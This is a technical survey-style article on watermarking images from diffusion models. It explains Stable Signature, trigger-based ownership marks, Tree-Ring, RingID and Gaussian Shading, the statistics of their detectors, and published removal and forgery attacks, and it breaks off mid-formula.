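# Watermarking and the security of diffusion models

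## How diffusion models and watermarks work

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney work this way. A digital watermark is a signal in a file that people cannot see but a program can detect. The word comes from papermaking, where Italian papermakers from the thirteenth century used wire moulds to leave a maker's mark in the sheet, visible against the light. Film studios later used digital watermarks to trace leaked DVDs, and research on them revived around 2020 with the spread of image generators and language models, as Fernandez (2025) recounts in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*.

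Providers of image generators want watermarks so they can later tell whether an image came from their model, and sometimes which user made it. One alternative is a forensic detector, which looks for traces that generators leave by accident. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) report that the best detector they knew of caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about 1% of other images. Another alternative, signed metadata, is extremely hard to forge, but it disappears when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file again. A watermark is part of the image itself, so it can survive both. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that China requires such watermarks and the European Union's AI Act provides for them.

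### From noise to image

Diffusion models learn by watching images dissolve. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from a training image x_0 and mix in Gaussian noise, that is, independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After t steps the result is

x_t = √(a_t) x_0 + √(1 − a_t) ε

where ε is the noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. The squares of the two weights always add up to one, so the mixture keeps roughly the same overall spread. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. On their schedule the image has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500 and the noise about 0.96; by step 1,000 the image's weight is below 0.01 and nothing recognisable is left. Fine, low-contrast texture drowns early and large shapes last longest. The formula also reaches any noise level in one jump, without the steps in between.

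During training, the network takes x_t and the step number as input and predicts the noise ε. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. Generation runs in reverse, beginning with pure noise, called the starting noise, and subtracting part of the predicted noise at each step.

In the procedure of Ho and colleagues, each step but the last also adds a little fresh noise, so the same starting noise can lead to different pictures. A later sampler called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) adds no fresh noise. At each step it solves the formula above for x_0 to estimate the clean image, then mixes that estimate with the predicted noise at the next lower noise level. Once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, the starting noise completely determines the image, and a family of watermarks depends on this.

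Doing all of it on pixels is expensive. In 2021 a strong pixel-based model needed about five days on one high-end graphics processor to make 50,000 images. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cut the cost by moving the process into a compressed array of numbers, the latent. Their design has three parts:

- An encoder compresses an image into a latent. With a downsampling factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.
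- A denoiser does the noise removal inside the latent, and the text prompt steers it at every step.
- A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

Generating an image from text requires only the denoiser and the decoder. The encoder is used for training, editing existing images, and reading some watermarks. Rombach and colleagues designed the compression to drop only details that people cannot see. A faint watermark is such a detail, so encoding and decoding an image may be enough to damage it.

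### Inversion

Because DDIM is deterministic, one can run it backwards from a finished image to estimate the starting noise. This process, called inversion, is only approximate. To go from x_t down to x_{t−1}, the sampler uses the network's noise prediction at x_t. Reversing the step exactly requires the same prediction, but x_t is now the unknown. Inversion therefore usually uses the prediction at x_{t−1} instead and assumes that the two are nearly equal. This assumption is reasonable for tiny steps, but practical samplers take a few dozen large ones, and the errors accumulate.

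Someone inverting an image usually doesn't have the prompt that produced it. Most generation also uses guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence and which inversion cannot undo exactly. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) found that inversion without the prompt still worked well enough to detect a watermark.

Latent diffusion adds another source of error, because decoding a latent into an image and encoding the image again does not return quite the same latent. In *TraceMark-LDM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that without this round trip, the error in each entry of the recovered noise stayed within about ±0.6, on noise with a standard deviation of 1. The round trip increased the error, and distorting the image increased it further. Among the half of the entries furthest from zero, more than 95 percent kept their sign, but this fell to nearly 70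 percent when the images were distorted, where guessing would give 50. Even at that rate, a detector can read a bit by majority vote if the embedder repeated it over many entries.

Much of the work on inversion has tried to reduce the step error, mostly for image editing. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *FARI*, argue that this is the wrong target for watermarks, because JPEG compression or blur shifts inversion's starting point and that shift outweighs the step error. They trained a one-step inverter on distorted images for about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. It verified watermarks more robustly than standard 50-step inversion, though it recovered the noise slightly less precisely on clean images.

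### The parts of a watermark

A watermarking system has an embedder, which puts the mark in, and a detector, which looks for it. The payload is the string of bits that the mark carries, such as a user's number. Some marks, called zero-bit watermarks, have no payload, and the detector reports only whether the mark is there. Many systems add redundancy to the payload before embedding it, so that it can be recovered even if a few bits are misread.

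The key is the secret that the embedder and detector share. Cao and colleagues base their formal definition on an old rule of cryptography, that security should depend only on the key, even if everyone knows the algorithm. Others use the term more loosely. Fernandez notes that in systems built from neural networks, the detector's weights serve as the key, while Wen and colleagues use the word for a pattern. By Cao and colleagues' stricter standard, neither Tree-Ring nor Stable Signature, two of the best-known schemes for diffusion models, has a cryptographic key.

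Watermarks for generated images can be added at different stages. A separate program adds a post-hoc watermark to a finished image. HiDDeN, a 2018 system that many later ones copy, trains two networks together, one to add a faint pattern that encodes the watermark's bits and the other to read them back after cropping, compression and similar damage. Post-hoc watermarks also work on photographs, but users of an open model can easily switch them off. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a user could switch off the post-hoc watermark in Stable Diffusion's published code by disabling a single line.

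An in-generation watermark is added while the model makes the image. A provider can build it into the model's weights, where it remains even if the weights are published. The provider can also put it in the starting noise, which requires no retraining, but anyone who runs the model privately can then start from ordinary noise and get an unmarked image. Cao and colleagues consider in-generation marks the more resilient kind, but this is hard to accept as a general rule because their catalogue lists removal attacks against both.

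Every design has to balance visibility, robustness and payload size. A typical post-hoc embedder computes a pattern δ and adds αδ to the original image, where α sets the strength. A larger α helps the mark survive compression but makes it easier to see. A longer payload spreads the same faint signal over more bits, which makes each bit harder to read. Published payloads for generated images range from 48 bits in Stable Signature to 256 in Gaussian Shading and about 2,500 in a scheme based on pseudorandom codes. Starting-noise marks avoid the visible pattern because they add nothing to the finished image, but they may reduce image quality or variety if they make the starting noise less random.

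### The bit-matching test

If the payload has 48 bits, the detector reads 48 bits from a suspect image and counts how many match the payload. It cannot require all 48 to match, because cropping or compression will have flipped some, so it needs a lower threshold.

The answer comes from unmarked images. If an image carries no mark, each bit the detector reads should match with probability one half, like a coin toss, and the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. There are 2^48 possible strings, about 281 trillion. Roughly 88 million of them agree with the payload in 41 or more places. The chance that an unmarked image reaches 41 matches is therefore

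P(matches ≥ 41) = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2^48 ≈ 3.1 × 10^−7

or about 3 in 10 million. A threshold of 40 would let through 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate under one in a million. It leaves room for seven wrong bits.

Such a strict limit makes sense at scale. A site that receives a billion unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 300 of them at this threshold. With the forensic detector, which has a false positive rate of one in a hundred, it would flag ten million. For a service like Google's SynthID, which marks images in very large numbers, the false positive rate matters as much as the share of marked images it catches. Researchers therefore report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, because the share of correctly read bits can be high even when there are too many false alarms.

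Identifying a user is harder than detecting a mark because the detector compares the image with every user's payload, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If a single test has a false positive rate of p, the rate for N users is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to Np. For 1,000 users, a threshold of 41 matching bits would give about 3 false matches in 10,000 unmarked images. Fernandez and colleagues raise the threshold to 44, which brings the rate back under one in a million but allows only four wrong bits.

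For a false-positive rate of one in a million, about 65 percent of the bits must be correct with a 256-bit payload, compared with 85 percent with a 48-bit payload. A longer payload can therefore be easier to detect even though its individual bits are less reliable, provided they do not become too unreliable.

The calculation holds only if the bits from unmarked images behave like independent fair coin flips, and a neural detector does not guarantee that. Fernandez and colleagues found that the raw bits from ordinary images were biased and correlated, and they had to add a correcting transformation to the detector before the formula applied. *Gaussian Shading* (2024) reports a test on 50,000 unmarked photographs in which the measured false positive rates nearly matched the predicted ones. However, a sample of 50,000 is too small to confirm a rate of one in a million, so everyone relies on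 the formula for rates that low.

### Removal, forgery and access

An attacker may try to remove a watermark so that the detector misses it, or forge one so that the detector finds a mark the owner never added. In both cases, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the image that makes the detector wrong. Against the 48-bit test, removal requires at least eight wrong bits, and forgery requires at least 41 correct ones. A careful attacker also avoids flipping too many bits when removing a mark, because an image in which nearly all bits disagree with the payload is as improbable as one in which nearly all agree. Some detectors check for both, so attackers try to get about half the bits wrong against these detectors.

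Removing a watermark lets a generated image pass as unmarked. Forging one can falsely attribute an offensive picture to a company or user who did not make it, and enough such cases would make the watermark worthless as evidence. Authors classify these threats differently. Cao and colleagues treat survival under attack as robustness and reserve "security" for forgery and unauthorised reading, while Fernandez counts every deliberate attack, including removal, under security. A claim that a watermark is "robust" may therefore mean only that it survives JPEG compression.

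What an attacker can achieve depends on what they can access. Cao and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of access, which fall roughly into four levels.

| Access | What the attacker has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | Marked images, perhaps unmarked ones too, and any proxy model | Redrawing an image with the proxy model; averaging many images to expose a pattern they share |
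| Detector queries | The detector's verdicts, or its scores and decoded bits | Trial and error, much faster with scores than with a bare yes or no |
| Model weights | A full copy of the generator | Generating without the mark, or retraining the model until the mark disappears from all its output |
| Key | The secret used for embedding and reading | Checking each attempt in private, and in many schemes embedding a valid mark at will |

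The lowest level of access matters most, because seven of the nine removal attacks that Cao and colleagues tabulate, and all seven forgery attacks, need neither the detector nor the target model's weights. Keeping the detector secret therefore solves only a small part of the problem. Wen and colleagues assumed an even weaker adversary, who applies only common manipulations such as rotation or blur, so their robustness results do not cover an attacker who has a diffusion model.

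### Three roles for one machine

Diffusion models can both add and remove watermarks. A provider can build a watermark into a model's weights or into the starting noise. Diffusion models can also watermark existing images. ZoDiac inverts a photograph to estimate its starting noise, places a pattern in that noise, and adjusts the noise until the model reproduces nearly the same photograph with the pattern inside. To remove a watermark by regeneration, an attacker adds some noise to the marked image, which obscures the faint signal along with the fine texture, and then has a diffusion model restore the image. The model fills in plausible new texture, and its training does not favour texture that contains the mark.

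In *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models*, Duan, Guan and colleagues (2025) found that earlier reviews covered either how diffusion models help protect content or watermarking inside diffusion models, but missed how the two affect each other. They sort the methods into three classes. Data-driven passive methods mark the training images, or fine-tune a model on marked examples, so that the model learns the mark. Sampling-driven passive methods change how the model generates images by altering its sampling procedure or internal parameters. Adversarial proactive methods add faint changes to an owner's pictures to make it harder for diffusion models to learn from them or edit them well. Glaze, a tool for artists, is an example of this third class.

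The last class counts as watermarking only in a loose sense, because a protective perturbation needs no payload or detector, and people judge it by whether a model's output looks spoiled. The same denoising can remove both these perturbations and faint watermarks. The survey is less reliable on identification. Duan and colleagues write that Stable Signature cannot tell one user from another, but Fernandez and colleagues gave 1,000 copies of a model different payloads and traced images back to the copy that made them.

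## Stable Signature, a watermark trained into the image decoder

Stable Signature hides its payload in the weights of the decoder, the network that turns a finished latent into pixels. Every picture from a latent diffusion model passes through the decoder, so a provider can mark all of the model's output by changing the decoder without changing the denoiser. Fernandez and colleagues designed the method with leaked and published models in mind, because users of such models can easily delete a post-hoc watermark.

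### Training the extractor, then the decoder

The provider builds the detector first. Fernandez and colleagues train an embedder and an extractor together, as in HiDDeN, and damage the image at random between the two. For each bit the extractor outputs a number m′_i, whose sign gives the bit. Training minimises the message loss

L_m = −Σ [ m_i log σ(m′_i) + (1 − m_i) log(1 − σ(m′_i)) ]

where m_i is the true bit, 0 or 1, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One can read σ(m′_i) as the extractor's estimate of the probability that the bit is 1. If the bit really is 1, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, a coin toss of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a confident mistake at 0.1 adds 2.3.

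Stable Signature then discards the embedder. It was needed only to train the extractor, so its patterns didn't have to be invisible, and relaxing that requirement allowed a longer payload.

In the second phase the extractor's weights stay frozen and the provider chooses one payload. The model's encoder turns a training photograph into a latent, and two decoders turn that latent back into an image: the original decoder and a copy under training. The loss for the copy has two parts:

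L = L_m + λ L_i

The message loss L_m now penalises the copy whenever the frozen extractor fails to read the chosen payload in its image. The image loss L_i penalises visible differences between the two decoders' images. Changes that are harder to see are penalised less, so a change in a busy texture adds less to the loss than the same change in a clear sky. The weight λ, 2 by default, balances the two losses, and raising it gives cleaner images but more misread bits.

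Because the payload stays the same throughout this phase, the copy learns to add it to whatever it decodes. The fine-tuning uses fewer than 500 images and takes about a minute on one graphics processor, whereas training Stable Diffusion cost around $600,000. The marked decoder has the same architecture as the original and takes no longer to run.

### What the mark survived in 2023

Fernandez and colleagues tested ten different 48-bit payloads on an in-house text-to-image model, with 1,000 images for each. These were the shares of bits that the extractor read correctly:

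| Change to the image | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Brightness doubled | 97% |
| Crop that keeps a tenth of the image | 95% |
| Half cropped away, brightened and lightly compressed | 92% |
| Resizing by a factor of 0.7 | 91% |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 88% |

At a false positive rate of one in a billion, the detector caught 99 percent of unaltered images, 84 percent of those cropped to a tenth, and 65 percent of those with the combined edit.

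Some of this resilience depends on whether the designers anticipated the damage and trained the extractor on it. In a smaller test with 16-bit payloads, an extractor trained without JPEG compression recovered 50 percent of the bits from compressed images, no better than guessing, while one trained with it recovered 90 percent. For 90-degree rotation, accuracy was 56 percent without such training and 99 percent with it.

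Marked and unmarked versions differed by an average of about 3 percent of the full brightness range, which is large for a watermark. But the decoder had learned to put the mark in textured areas and avoid flat backgrounds, so viewers who saw only the marked version had little to notice. Flat images are harder to mark because they have little texture, and they account for most of the errors in reading the mark from unaltered images.

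Stable Signature's advantage was that it was built into the decoder's weights. The post-hoc watermark HiDDeN was more robust in the comparison: 98 percent of its bits were read correctly after the combined edit, against 92 percent for Stable Signature. However, HiDDeN's bits were not independent, so the usual false-positive calculation did not apply to them. Accuracy for the frequency-based watermark in Stable Diffusion's first public release dropped to 51 or 52 percent after any of the three main edits.

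### Telling users apart

Stable Signature's extractor outputs 48 separate bits, enough to tell many customers' payloads apart. Duan and colleagues claim that Stable Signature cannot identify users, but they base this claim on mistakenly describing the extractor as a binary classifier that detects only whether an image came from the model.

In the test with 1,000 marked copies, each copy made 100 images. Fernandez and colleagues then simulated a larger customer base by adding the payloads of users who had generated nothing. With 100,000 users, they identified the right one for 98 percent of unaltered images but only 40 percent after the combined edit. They never named the wrong user. Accuracy drops because, at that scale, 46 of the 48 bits must match to keep false positives under one in a million, and the combined edit flips nearly four on average. If the errors are independent, someone who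 publishes three images edited this way still has roughly an 80 percent chance of being caught at least once.

Two customers can try to avoid identification by averaging the weights of their copies. The extractor still reads every bit on which their payloads agree, and returns random values where they differ. Cryptographers who trace leaked films have long worked with this pattern and have codes that identify at least one member of such a group. Fernandez and colleagues suggested these codes as an improvement but did not implement them.

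### Whoever holds the decoder can change it

Publishing the model's weights gives users the decoder that adds the watermark. The simplest way to avoid the watermark is to replace that decoder with an unmarked one trained for the same latents, which is already public for many models. Even the 2.2-billion-parameter model in Fernandez and colleagues' experiments used an autoencoder that open models share. An unmarked decoder can also remove the watermark from finished images. Passing a marked image through the original encoder and unmarked decoder erased the payload with little visible damage, while unrelated autoencoders had to degrade the image noticeably to erase it. Fernandez and colleagues answer that a provider need not release the original decoder, but this helps only if it isn't already public.

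A user who has no clean decoder can try to remove the watermark by fine-tuning the marked one. Fernandez and colleagues tried this by continuing the training without the message loss. They found that artefacts appeared before the bit accuracy fell very far, and concluded that the mark was hard to remove from the model without spoiling its images.

About a year later, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) overturned that conclusion in *Stable Signature is Unstable*. They retrained the marked decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 so that its output matched ordinary unmarked photographs, with extra loss terms to keep fine detail. More than 94 percent of the images from the altered model escaped detection. (The paper defines its "evasion rate" as the opposite quantity, evidently by mistake.) Bit accuracy fell below 66 percent, while the detector needed about 77. That may still be above chance, so a trace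 of the payload could remain, but it is too weak for a detector that judges one image at a time.

The altered decoders still produced good images. Hu and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are statistically more alike. Compared with the marked model's own output, the altered decoders' images scored 18 and 26, while images compressed with JPEG heavily enough to defeat the detector equally often scored 61. FID is only a rough guide here because the test set had just 100 images, but the sample pictures are consistent with the scores.

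The two scores come from attacks with and without the model's encoder. Retraining took 14 minutes on one graphics processor when the attacker had the encoder, and about six days without it. Withholding the encoder therefore slows the attack considerably, but the retraining only has to be done once, and every later image is unmarked without further work.

*Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Simpler attacks on the pixels failed against the watermarks it examined, but fine-tuning the generator lowered detection accuracy to nearly 70.8 percent while preserving image quality. The attacker had no access to the internals of the real watermark reader.

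### Moving the mark into the denoiser

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *AquaLoRA* that the mark should sit in the denoiser. The denoiser holds most of what the model has learned, so a user can't replace it, as they could the decoder, without losing the model's abilities. The argument is strongest for the customised versions of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists trade online, because the owner's contribution is in the denoiser and there may be no unmarked copy to use instead.

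Their method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B. AquaLoRA inserts a diagonal matrix S between them, so the marked weights are

W + A S B

and the payload sets the numbers on the diagonal of S. Every bit equal to 1 adds its own learned vector to the diagonal, and a 0 adds nothing. The provider can issue a copy with a new payload by recalculating S, with no further training, and then merge everything into one set of ordinary weights.

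The training starts with a pattern in latent space that is the same for every image with a given payload, because networks learn uniform patterns more easily. The denoiser then learns to shift its output by that pattern. Feng and colleagues take the training targets from the original denoiser's predictions because using real photographs would make the model's style drift towards the photographs. The uniformity may make it easier for an attacker to find the pattern by averaging many images.

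Later schemes use this approach or share its aim. SleeperMark aims for marks that survive when users fine-tune a model for new tasks. *AngelFingerprint* (2026) marks Stable Diffusion 3 by altering only weight values, and treats fine-tuning and low-precision storage as the two changes that a mark must withstand after release. It argues that the mark is secure because the marked model looks like any other fine-tuned model, with no separate module for an attacker to find and remove. This argument is weak by itself, because Stable Signature had no separate module either, and Hu and colleagues did not need to find one to remove its mark. However, the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 2.1 has about ten times as many parameters as the decoder, so retraining it takes more compute and risks more of the model's quality.

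The best measured resistance to fine-tuning comes from a method that takes more computation. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, put a 64-bit payload into every training image and trained small models from scratch. After fine-tuning, the detector still read at least 98.7 percent of the bits correctly on each of the four datasets. However, these models generated images only 32 or 64 pixels a side, and nobody retrains a large commercial model just to change its watermark.

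Watermarks placed in the starting noise are not built into the decoder, but reading them requires the model's encoder. In *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that a dishonest supplier can tamper with that encoder so that chosen images escape detection while detection works as usual on the rest.

### Proving who owns the model

All of these marks are meant to reveal where an image came from. A company may instead worry that a competitor is running a stolen copy of its model behind a website. If every output carries a mark, the company can check the competitor's published images without access to the model. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls this box-free watermarking and contrasts it with black-box marks, which appear only when someone sends the model a particular input, called the trigger.

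Zhao and colleagues also built a mark of the second kind. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce a set image, such as a scannable QR code, when given the meaningless prompt "[V]". This took 15 minutes on four graphics processors and needed none of the original training data. Fine-tuning on that single pair left the model unable to draw anything else in detail, so they added a penalty on the total change in the weights. Ordinary images were spoiled if the penalty was too small, and the QR code was unreadable if it was too large. A prompt such as "a photo of [V]" also worked as a trigger, but the set image then leaked into other pictures whose prompts used the same common words.

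In *Watermarking Diffusion Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) hid the trigger inside ordinary sentences. In their NaiveWM, the nonsense word "ikun" anywhere in the prompt makes the model generate the owner's image. In FixedWM, it works only after the second word. To teach the model this restriction, they also had to train it on prompts with "ikun" elsewhere, paired with normal pictures. FixedWM is harder to discover by accident, but it reduced image quality more. FID against real photographs rose from 28.3 to 31.7 with FixedWM and to 29.5 with NaiveWM.

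The evidence that the triggers work is weaker than the evidence for a bit string. Over 100 images per method, the average squared error between the output and the owner's image was about 0.12, compared with 0.21 to 0.24 for an unmarked model. Liu and colleagues set no threshold and gave no false positive rate, so the case rests on visible resemblance. They also concede that someone who knows the trigger can easily erase it with existing techniques. An owner who reveals the trigger publicly to prove a theft may therefore be able to use it only once. Zhao and colleagues found that their marked model still produced good images after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, but they list sensitivity to such fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

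Some diffusion models take no prompt at all and have nowhere to put a trigger word. For these, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process*, trained a second, hidden generation process into the same network, a scheme they call WDM. If x_t is a noisy version of the owner's secret picture and b is a fixed trigger image, the hidden process works on the blend

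x̃_t = γ x_t + (1 − γ) b

with γ between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the noise both in ordinary noisy images and in these blends. To recover the secret picture, the owner starts from random noise and feeds the network the blend at each step. Ordinary generation never mixes in b, so the mark stays out of the model's normal output.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the recovered picture was almost identical to the original, with a structural similarity of 0.997 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.03 for an unmarked model. Marking the model barely changed the quality of its ordinary images. Peng and colleagues then tested whether the recovered pictures were closer to the original than slightly noised copies of it, and obtained p-values too small for the computer to represent. Although these p-values show how good the match is, they don't give the rate at which the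 test would wrongly identify an unmarked model as marked, and the study compared too few unmarked models to estimate that rate.

WDM's watermark survived storing the model at half precision, but only limited fine-tuning. The test for the mark failed once the fine-tuning data reached 20 percent of the amount used to embed it. Under a more lenient score, which counts only successful recoveries, the mark was still detectable at 50 percent. Peng and colleagues suspect that the network forgets the hidden process when the new training no longer includes it.

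The marks differ in what they can prove and in who is able to check:

| Mark | What a successful check shows | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | The image came from a particular copy of the model | Whoever holds the extractor; one image is enough |
| Trigger prompt | The service runs the owner's model or something derived from it | Anyone who knows the trigger and can send prompts |
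| WDM | The weights derive from the owner's | The owner or a trusted examiner with a full copy of the weights |

Getting the access needed to check for a watermark is often difficult. A thief who offers only a website will not hand over the weights, so WDM is useful mainly when the stolen model has leaked or a court orders its disclosure. Stable Signature needs the least access, but its extractor must stay private, since someone who has it can optimise an image until it carries another customer's payload. The public therefore has to trust the provider's report of the result, whereas anyone can see the QR code that a trigger prompt produces.

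Two more recent designs are meant to work without triggers. *Embedding Watermarks in Diffusion Process for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Yang, Peng and Jia, 2024) makes the owner's symbol appear halfway through generation and vanish by the end. Averaging many half-finished images brings out its outline, so the examiner needs to see the intermediate steps. The method ties the mark to the main training task so that removing it should damage the model. *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting* (2026) leaves the weights untouched and searches for starting noise that the owner's model in particular turns into an image with a readable payload. An owner could use this on a model already in circulation, provided the suspect service accepts starting noise from outside.

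Marks added by fine-tuning also allow a thief to claim ownership. If an owner can implant a QR code in 15 minutes, a thief can add a second one to the stolen copy, which will then respond to both triggers. The owner can best rebut this claim by producing an earlier copy that carries only the owner's mark, or a dated record of the trigger deposited with a third party before release.

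## Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, watermarks in the starting noise

Two schemes shaped later work on watermarks in the starting noise, which leave the model unchanged. Tree-Ring (2023) places a fixed pattern in the noise, and its detector checks only whether that pattern is present. Gaussian Shading (2024) stores a 256-bit payload. Both detectors recover the noise by inversion.

### Rings in the Fourier transform

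Tree-Ring first applies a Fourier transform to the noise, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. Each entry is a complex number that gives the strength and position of one wave. Entries near the centre describe broad waves, entries near the edge describe fine ripples, and each wave runs in the direction from the centre to its entry. Wen and colleagues overwrite the entries inside a circle around the centre with a pattern, leave the others random, and reverse the transform. In their main experiments, the circle had a radius of 10, so it covered a little over 300 of the 4,096 entries in one of the latent's four layers.

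The pattern consists of rings, each with a single value drawn at random. Waves of the same width lie at the same distance from the centre of the Fourier transform, so a ring gives one value to every wave of that width, whatever its direction. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and rotation leaves a ring unchanged. However, the rings are in the starting noise, while the user rotates the finished picture, and nothing guarantees that a rotated picture inverts to rotated noise. Wen and colleagues relied on their experiments for this step and described the result as curious.

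The mark mainly affects the picture's composition. Broad waves in the starting noise help determine where the model puts large shapes, so a marked and an unmarked image from the same prompt and random seed may differ in layout, or even in the number of objects. A viewer who sees only the marked image has no reason to find its layout odd, since other random noise could have produced it. Some of the pattern also reaches the pixels directly, so averaging many marked pictures brings out a faint common ripple, according to *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024).

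To check an image, the detector inverts it, applies the Fourier transform to the recovered noise, and measures the average distance from the key:

d = (1/|M|) Σ |k_i − y_i|

Here M is the set of marked entries, |M| is their number, k_i is the key's value at entry i, and y_i is the recovered value. A small distance means that the image carries the mark. The provider can set the threshold by testing sample images or by calculating a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would match the key this well by chance. For the p-value, Wen and colleagues use squared distances:

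η = (1/σ²) Σ |k_i − y_i|²

where σ² is the average squared size of the recovered entries. If an unmarked image inverts to pure Gaussian noise, η follows a known curve, the noncentral chi-squared distribution, with an average of |M| + Σ|k_i|²/σ². A value far below that average is unlikely to be an accident.

The p-value's accuracy depends on the assumption about unmarked images. Wen and colleagues support that assumption with a histogram of the noise recovered from a natural image. Yang and colleagues later found that the outlines of a picture remain visible in the errors of its recovered noise. These errors are strongest in the low frequencies, where Tree-Ring places its mark, so very small p-values call for some caution.

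Wen and colleagues compared the rings with two other keys, a circle filled with zeros and a circle filled with random values. They scored each by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random marked image matches the key better than a random unmarked one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Key | Rotation by 75 degrees | Cropping and enlarging | Added noise | Average, including unaltered images |
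|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.877 | 0.963 |
| Random values | 0.486 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.918 |
| Rings | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

Zeros survive rotation best, but they allow only one key and lower image quality the most. FID rose from 25.3 without a mark to 26.6 with zeros and 25.9 with rings. Random values affect quality the least, but they do not survive rotation.

The detector had an average AUC of 0.975, but at a false positive rate of one percent, which is very loose, it caught only 69 percent of watermarked images on average. For RivaGAN, the best post-hoc watermark in the comparison, the figure was 45 percent. The detector worked without the number of steps the generator had taken, and it still worked when the generator followed the prompt much more strictly than usual.

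### Telling one key from another

Wen and colleagues left open how many keys Tree-Ring could support, and whether every user could have one. *RingID* (Ci, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that Tree-Ring was unreliable with as few as 32 keys. In its tests, the detector chose from a list of keys the one nearest to the recovered pattern. With 32 keys, it identified the correct key for 79 percent of unaltered images but only 2 percent of rotated ones. With 2,048 keys, it did so for 20 percent of unaltered images and none of the rotated ones.

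These results are hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.935 under rotation. Ci and colleagues traced the difference to an unintended side effect of the embedding. Tree-Ring writes arbitrary complex values into the Fourier transform of the starting noise. Transforming back yields numbers with an imaginary part, which Tree-Ring discards because a diffusion model accepts only real numbers. This has the same effect as averaging each entry in the Fourier transform with the complex conjugate of the entry on the opposite side of the centre. The averaging shrinks the marked entries, which brings them closer to any key, whether or not the rings are intact.

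In a simplified setting, Ci and colleagues calculate that the average distance from the key shrinks by a factor of √3/2, or about 0.87. If a recovered entry and the key's value are unrelated and each has variance 1, their difference has variance 2. Averaging two independent values halves the variance of the recovered entry, so the difference has variance 1.5, and typical distances shrink by a factor of √(1.5/2) = √3/2.

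The shift helps separate marked from unmarked images even after rotation has destroyed the rings. It doesn't help tell keys apart because it is the same for every key. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) points out that such a systematic shift also helps attackers, who can estimate it by averaging many marked images.

RingID, an improved scheme by Ci and colleagues, corrects several faults. To test each correction, they removed it and counted how many rotated images the detector still matched to the right one of 2,048 keys. With all the corrections in place, the detector matched 86 percent of the images correctly.

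| Fault in Tree-Ring | Correction in RingID | Score without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| In the latent, the pattern is strongest in the corners, which rotation cuts off | Move the pattern to the middle | 0% |
| Discarding the imaginary part damages the rings | Write only patterns that leave no imaginary part | 1% |
| Random ring values make many keys look alike | Allow only two values per ring, one positive and one negative | 12% |
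| Rings drawn on a coarse grid are jagged | Draw rounder rings | 62% |
| One kind of pattern cannot survive every change | Add a random pattern in another layer and use whichever matches better | 82% |

Eleven rings with two possible values each give 2^11 = 2,048 keys. With that many keys, RingID identified the right one for 82 percent of images on average, compared with 7 percent for Tree-Ring, at nearly the same image quality. RingID still did poorly on images that had been cropped and enlarged, identifying the right key for only 8 percent. Enlarging part of a picture makes its waves broader, which moves every ring towards the centre, so the rings no longer line up with the key. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025) proposes another Fourier-based successor and keeps the same nearest-key test.

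An independent reproduction also failed to confirm Tree-Ring's resistance to rotation, so the original AUC of 0.935 is not reliable. With 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked images, *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.463 under rotation, no better than guessing, although its results for unaltered and blurred images nearly matched the original ones. Changing the model version, the sampler or the layer that held the mark did not help. The score is close to the 0.486 that Wen and colleagues had measured for random values without rings.

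### Gaussian Shading: payload bits as signs

Gaussian Shading works on the noise values themselves. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion's latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values. The scheme copies each of the payload's 256 bits 64 times, giving one bit for each value, and then encrypts the string with a stream cipher, which combines it with a sequence of bits generated from a secret key. The result looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone without the key.

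Each encrypted bit decides which half of the normal distribution, the bell curve, a noise value comes from. A 0 requires a negative value and a 1 a positive value. The size of the value stays random. In *Gaussian Shading* the formula for one bit per value is

z = Φ⁻¹((u + b)/2)

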